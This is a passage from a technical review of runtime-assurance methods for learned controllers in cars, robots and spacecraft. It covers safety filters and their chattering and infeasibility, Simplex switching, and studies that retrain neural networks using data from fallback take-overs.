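Hobbs and colleagues write that filters eliminate chatter because their output varies smoothly with the state and the requested command. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as the filters' main drawback. The lane example shows how both can be right. The first claim depends on the filter responding continuously, but real software holds each command for a control period.

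Suppose the margin is 1 centimetre and the car is moving outwards at 2 centimetres per second. With c = 2, the largest permitted acceleration is zero. At 3 centimetres per second, the filter requires an inward acceleration of 0.67 metres per second squared. Over a 50-millisecond period, this changes the speed by 3.3 centimetres per second, more than three times the excess of 1 centimetre per second. The car is now moving slightly inwards, so the condition no longer restricts the command. If the network then outputs +1, the filter passes it unchanged, and after another period the car is moving outwards at almost 5 centimetres per second.

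This over-correction becomes self-sustaining when h falls below half a control period times 1 metre per second, or 2.5 centimetres. The command then alternates between +1 and an inward correction about ten times a second, while the car moves by only millimetres. This closely resembles the chattering of hard switching, although the software never switches controllers.

Dividing by w in the condition causes the problem. As the car slows down near the limit, the permitted acceleration becomes extremely sensitive to small changes and measurement errors. At an outward speed of 5 centimetres per second, an error of 2 centimetres in the car's position changes the permitted acceleration by 1.6 metres per second squared. When w is zero, the condition no longer depends on the command. For the chattering of filters, Jäger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig on filters that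 become inactive because of wrong assumptions about how the command enters the condition.

One remedy is to choose a condition in which the command never drops out. The engineers might first limit the outward speed to w ≤ 2(0.8 − y), so that the car has to slow down as it approaches the limit. Treating the remaining speed margin as a barrier function, again with c = 2, gives

u ≤ 4(0.8 − y) − 4w.

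Engineers call this a *high-order* barrier condition. A 2-centimetre error in position now changes the permitted acceleration by only 0.08 metres per second squared, whatever the speed. With the same 50-millisecond period, the car approaches 0.8 metres without chattering, even if the network keeps outputting +1.

The trade-off is that the filter acts earlier, starting to slow a car drifting at half a metre per second when the offset reaches 0.3 metres instead of 0.49. Its condition can also require more than the steering can deliver. For a car 0.2 metres from the middle and moving outwards at 1.2 metres per second, the condition requires u ≤ −2.4, but the steering can reach only −2. The optimisation problem then has no solution, although full steering would stop the car at 0.56 metres.

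If the engineers replace the constant 2 with 1.1 in both steps, the steering can always meet the condition. But the filter then starts correcting a half-metre-per-second drift 11 centimetres before the car reaches the middle of the lane, which would interfere with a lot of ordinary driving.

### When no command satisfies the filter

An optimisation problem without a solution is called *infeasible*. Several limits together can also make a problem infeasible, even if the car could meet each one separately. Suppose a car drifting towards the right-hand line has to accelerate left at at least 1 metre per second squared, but a motorcycle on its left leaves room for at most 0.5. No steering command meets both limits. Braking earlier might have prevented the conflict, but a filter that uses only the present state does not add braking until one of its conditions requires it.

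Jäger and colleagues add that extra margins for uncertainty can cause infeasibility too, and that a solver which fails or finishes late puts the safety guarantee at risk. If the command doesn't enter the equations linearly, the problem may no longer be a quadratic program. A solution may then be hard to find, and engineers can't easily bound how long the search will take. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited steering remains an open problem, and some researchers now use machine learning for it.

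Engineers can make the problem solvable by allowing the filter to break a condition at a high penalty. The car then always receives a command, but the proof doesn't apply while the condition is broken. They can also keep a verified fallback ready and switch to it if the solver fails. The filter must then also keep the car in states from which the fallback can recover. This gives up some of the freedom that filtering was supposed to provide, and the emergency switch can be as abrupt as any other takeover.

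Another type of filter predicts the path the machine would follow under a backup controller and allows only commands that keep this path safe. Like Black-Box Simplex, it replaces some of the advance analysis with computation while the machine runs. Hobbs and colleagues mention a filter of this type whose backup controller was a neural network trained to approximate an optimal controller.

### Filters and switching compared

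Jäger and colleagues choose Simplex because filters chatter, blends are hard to certify and forecasting the network's behaviour takes too much computing time. They cite earlier literature for these objections and did not test a filter or a blend on their robot. Over 81,749 decisions, they measured that the Simplex test took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond period. A quadratic program with one or two unknowns might also fit comfortably into that period, so these timings alone don't rule out a filter.

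The trials also don't establish that Simplex chatters less. In simulation, Jäger and colleagues varied the hysteresis in their hand-back rule and found no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed from its path, but this deviation can stay small even while the controllers alternate rapidly. They suggest that the large recoverable set may prevent chattering without any hysteresis, and leave the question to future work.

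Dunlap and colleagues compared two switching designs and two filters on the same simulated spacecraft-docking task. The comparison doesn't include switch counts or measurements of thruster wear, so it can't show whether a filter is worth its extra computation.

Engineers who want to certify a machine have had another reason to prefer switching. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standards body ASTM based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on Simplex. A second version has since allowed for filters.

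## Retraining the learned controller to need fewer take-overs

Return rules and filters do not change the network. If it steers outwards at a certain point in the lane, it will probably do so again the next time it has control there, because it was never trained on where the recoverable set ends. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network on data from the take-overs.

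### How a take-over becomes training data

The method uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The algorithm, DDPG, trains two networks: one chooses the commands, and the other estimates how much future reward a command will bring in a given state. Training adjusts the first network to choose commands with high estimates. DDPG can learn from single, disconnected steps, which matters here because the network isn't in control while it retrains.

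1. The network proposes a command that fails the take-over test, and the fallback takes over.
2. The software records the state, the rejected command, the next state the model predicts for it, and a large negative reward. The machine never carries out the command.
3. While the fallback drives, the network runs in *shadow mode*, computing commands that don't reach the machine. The software adds some random variation to each one, simulates it for one period and records the result. Commands that pass the take-over test earn the ordinary reward for good performance, and the others earn the penalty.
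4. In every period under the fallback, the algorithm updates the network from the stored records.
5. When the hand-back condition holds, the updated network takes control.

For the drifting car in the earlier take-over example, the record would contain the car's state (0.4 metres, 1.2 metres per second), the network's outward command, the predicted state and the penalty. The next few records would cover the car's states during the recovery, which may have been rare in the network's original training.

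Phan and colleagues never store the fallback's commands, because a network that imitated them might also copy the fallback's poor performance. They keep the records from the original training, which new ones gradually replace, and found that this made retraining more stable.

The take-over test checks the updated network's commands exactly as before, so safety doesn't depend on the update improving the network. A bad update causes more take-overs. In the pendulum and pancreas trials, the simulation before each hand-back can also stop some bad updates from taking control. Retraining can't correct an error in the machine's model, though, because the same model is used to determine which commands are penalized.

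### Take-overs before and after

Phan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated machines. For the rover, the reward was −20,000 for a command that failed the take-over test and 10,000 for reaching the target. In all other periods, the rover lost 1 point plus 20 points for each metre between it and the target. Five metres from the target, the penalty for failing the test therefore equalled the points lost in about 200 ordinary periods.

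After retraining, the old and new networks each ran without a fallback from the same 1,000 starting states, and a run ended as soon as the network produced an unrecoverable command.

| Machine | Runs ended by an unrecoverable command, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 976 | 0 |

The rover result is the most convincing, because its network was reasonably good to begin with. The rover reached the target in 865 runs before retraining and in 970 after about 71,000 updates. The improvement was gradual: 79 runs ended in an unrecoverable command after 20,000 updates, and 43 did after 50,000. For comparison, Phan and colleagues also continued the original training, which started from random states. After 71,000 more updates, 108 runs still ended in an unrecoverable command, and after three million, 78 did. They attribute the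 difference to retraining near the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the comparison provides little evidence about new surroundings.

They deliberately under-trained the other two networks. The pancreas network caused take-overs in 250 of its first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. Ordinary further training might also have stopped the take-overs, but they compared the two methods only on the rover. The pancreas network's average total reward rose 2.9-fold, mostly because its runs no longer ended early, and its reward per period rose by about 27 per cent. They report only 61 updates for this trial, which is too few for 250 runs with take-overs and one update in every period under the fallback.

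Damare and colleagues retrained their microgrid's network using the slightly altered input states that had made it fail. They had found 8, 6 and 5 of these in three configurations of the grid, and all 19 caused a voltage violation when the network ran alone. With Simplex, control returned to the network after each take-over. They retrained the network on one state after another, carrying the updates forward, then ran it alone from all of them again.

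The result depended on the hand-back rule, whose parameter m sets how many periods the network should be able to drive before another take-over. With m = 2, the fallback drove for 7 or 8 periods per take-over on average, and some states still caused violations after retraining. With m = 3 or 4, it drove for 11 to 19 periods and none did. A later hand-back left more time for retraining. But Damare and colleagues used the same few states for retraining and testing, and don't report searching for new ones that would make the retrained network fail.

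Another method trained the network on the fallback's commands and the voltages that actually followed, which required no simulation. It worked about as well as shadow mode. It still added the network's rejected command to the records with a penalty of −1,000, which pure imitation would not do.

### Training with the safety mechanism active

Engineers can also run the safety mechanism from the start of training, when the network's commands are still almost random. This can make trial-and-error learning possible on real hardware. The network then learns to control a machine that corrects its mistakes, so what it learns depends heavily on what the training records contain about each correction.

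Suppose the network steers outwards at the edge of the recoverable set and the fallback steers the car back. If the training records omit the correction, they pair the outward command with a safe return to the lane. Training on them then does not discourage that command, and the network may learn to rely on the fallback in normal driving. In a Simplex system that can hand control back, such a network would keep triggering take-overs.

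If the software records the fallback's command instead, the record is accurate, but the network learns nothing about its own rejected command. Phan and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with DDPG and a second algorithm, training each for a million steps. All 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable command, after about 15 steps on average. When they penalised the rejected command and left the fallback's commands out of the records, all 1,000 runs lasted the full 500 steps.

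Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and…*. An ablation study removes parts of a method one at a time to find out which matter. The team trained 880 networks on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, with ten random seeds for each arrangement, and tested every network with the safety mechanism on and off. A network relied on correction if it did much worse with the mechanism off.

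The table shows the two-dimensional docking results for PPO, an algorithm that learns from what the current network does. One version of Simplex used a recoverable set computed in advance, and the other simulated the fallback at every step. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of runs that docked successfully with the mechanism on and off.

| Training | Corrected steps per run, set in advance | Docked, on / off | Corrected steps per run, simulated fallback | Docked, on / off |
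|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, no penalty | 269 | 60 / 47 | 191 | 73 / 27 |
| No mechanism, violations penalised | 1.0 | 67 / 68 | 0.6 | 91 / 93 |
| Corrections hidden | 242 | 85 / 83 | 137 | 92 / 34 |
| Corrections penalised | 1.1 | 88 / 89 | 108 | 73 / 46 |
| Fallback's command recorded | 371 | 0 / 0 | 456 | 2 / 0 |

When the corrections were hidden from the networks and the safe set was computed in advance, the mechanism corrected the spacecraft on 242 of about 349 steps. Without the mechanism, the networks still docked but broke the speed limits on about 155 steps per run. When the mechanism used a simulated fallback instead, turning it off reduced docking success from 92 to 34 per cent.

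Penalizing corrections almost eliminated them in the version of Simplex with a set computed in advance, but not in the other version. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the first version is best for training, but the size of the penalty may offer another explanation. Each corrected step subtracted 0.001 from the score, so 108 of them subtracted about 0.11, while docking added 1. Exceeding the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1 per step. Networks trained with hidden corrections scored about −22 under the first version, even with the mechanism on, which means they were often slightly over the limit. Under the other version they scored about +2. Networks that relied on the first version therefore probably incurred the larger penalty for speeding as well. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the correction penalty's size to future work.

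Chance also had a large effect on the results. The networks in the second row were trained without any mechanism, so their docking rates in the two halves of the table should agree when the mechanism is off. Instead, the rate was 68 per cent in one half and 93 per cent in the other.

Recording the fallback's command was disastrous for PPO in docking. On the pendulum, PPO networks trained this way needed about 28 corrections in 200 steps, and without corrections they failed after 65 steps on average. SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored records and explores more, learned the pendulum well in every arrangement. It rarely learned to dock, so we can infer little from its docking results about reliance on corrections. Overall, Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a safety mechanism and penalising violations worked best. This requires letting the machine break its limits during training,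 so it suits a simulator better than a real car. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend penalising corrections.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tests controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the safety mechanism and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a pole balanced on a cart. On the cart and on a quadrotor, the machine's state also strayed two to three times as far. The paper credits the mechanism with both guiding training and protecting the controller afterwards, but the test can't separate these effects because it removed everything at once. In another pendulum test, where the controller could not choose the waiting time, the mechanism replaced its command with the fallback's on 80.6 per cent of steps.

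### Continual learning on a walking robot

A network trained in a simulator may still fail on a real machine whose friction or delays differ. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, therefore continued training on a real four-legged robot with a Simplex fallback in place. The main controller's command is the sum of a fixed linear part and a learned part. Its safety reward compares two values of V = xᵀPx, the function whose ellipsoid V ≤ 1 defines the safe set:

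reward = V the model predicts with the fixed part alone − V the robot actually reaches.

The learned part earns a positive reward when it brings the robot closer to its target state than the fixed part would have. The full reward also includes a performance term. When V reaches 0.65, the fallback takes over for ten control periods, and the software replaces the learned controller's commands with the fallback's in the stored records.

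Cao and colleagues trained the controller in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, then set the real robot's target speed to 0.35. The simulator-trained controller broke the safety limits, and so did a copy that continued learning without a fallback. With Simplex, the robot stayed within its limits from the first 15-second run, but this is mostly evidence that the fallback worked. In the twentieth run, after about five minutes of walking, the researchers turned the fallback off and the robot still walked safely, which is evidence that the controller had learned. This is a single demonstration on one robot, and they don't report how often the fallback took over in the earlier runs.

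Recording the fallback's commands seems to have worked here, although it failed on Phan and colleagues' pendulum. One likely reason is that the safety reward falls as soon as the robot moves the wrong way, so the controller gets feedback well before a take-over. The controller was also well trained at the start. Cao and colleagues didn't compare this method with hiding or penalising the corrections.

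Two later papers develop similar designs. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) stores the fallback's whole recovery, from the safety boundary back to the region where the main controller learns by itself, and tests this on a simulated robot that follows waypoints. *Real-DRL* (2025) includes trials on a real four-legged robot and also addresses the shortage of dangerous situations in the training records. It considers safety when choosing which records to train on, so that ordinary walking doesn't crowd out the rare cases.

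### Fewer take-overs and smoother motion

A network that never triggers a take-over can still make a car weave. If the car swings 0.6 metres to each side of the middle every 6.3 seconds, y + w²/4 never exceeds 0.6, which is below the limit of 0.8. A penalty for unrecoverable commands doesn't prevent this, so the rest of the reward has to discourage it. The rewards used for Phan and colleagues' three machines and for the microgrid don't penalise sudden changes of command.

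| Study | Measure of take-overs or corrections | Measure of motion or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Runs with at least one unrecoverable command | Reward, and for the rover, targets reached |
| Damare and colleagues | Whether known bad states still caused violations | Time for the voltage to settle, and its deviation |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Corrected steps per run | Reward and successful dockings |
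| Cao and colleagues | None reported | Body height, forward speed and reward |
| *Learning When to Act* | Share of corrected steps in one test | Time between commands and size of the state |

Damare and colleagues come closest to measuring whether behaviour is steadier after retraining. In the first grid configuration, the voltage settled in 60.4 milliseconds after retraining instead of 67.5, and its average deviation once settled fell from 0.11 to 0.10 volts. These tests ran the network from ordinary starting states, so the small gain reflects better control by the network rather than less switching.

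The take-over figures also don't show whether chattering occurred. Phan and colleagues' test runs ended at the first unrecoverable command, so control could not switch back and forth. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking runs, 242 corrected steps could have come from one long intervention or more than a hundred short ones.

To make motion smoother, engineers could add a penalty for the difference between each command and the previous one. During shadow mode, the previous command comes from the fallback, so the penalty would also train the network to start close to the fallback's steering angle when it regains control.
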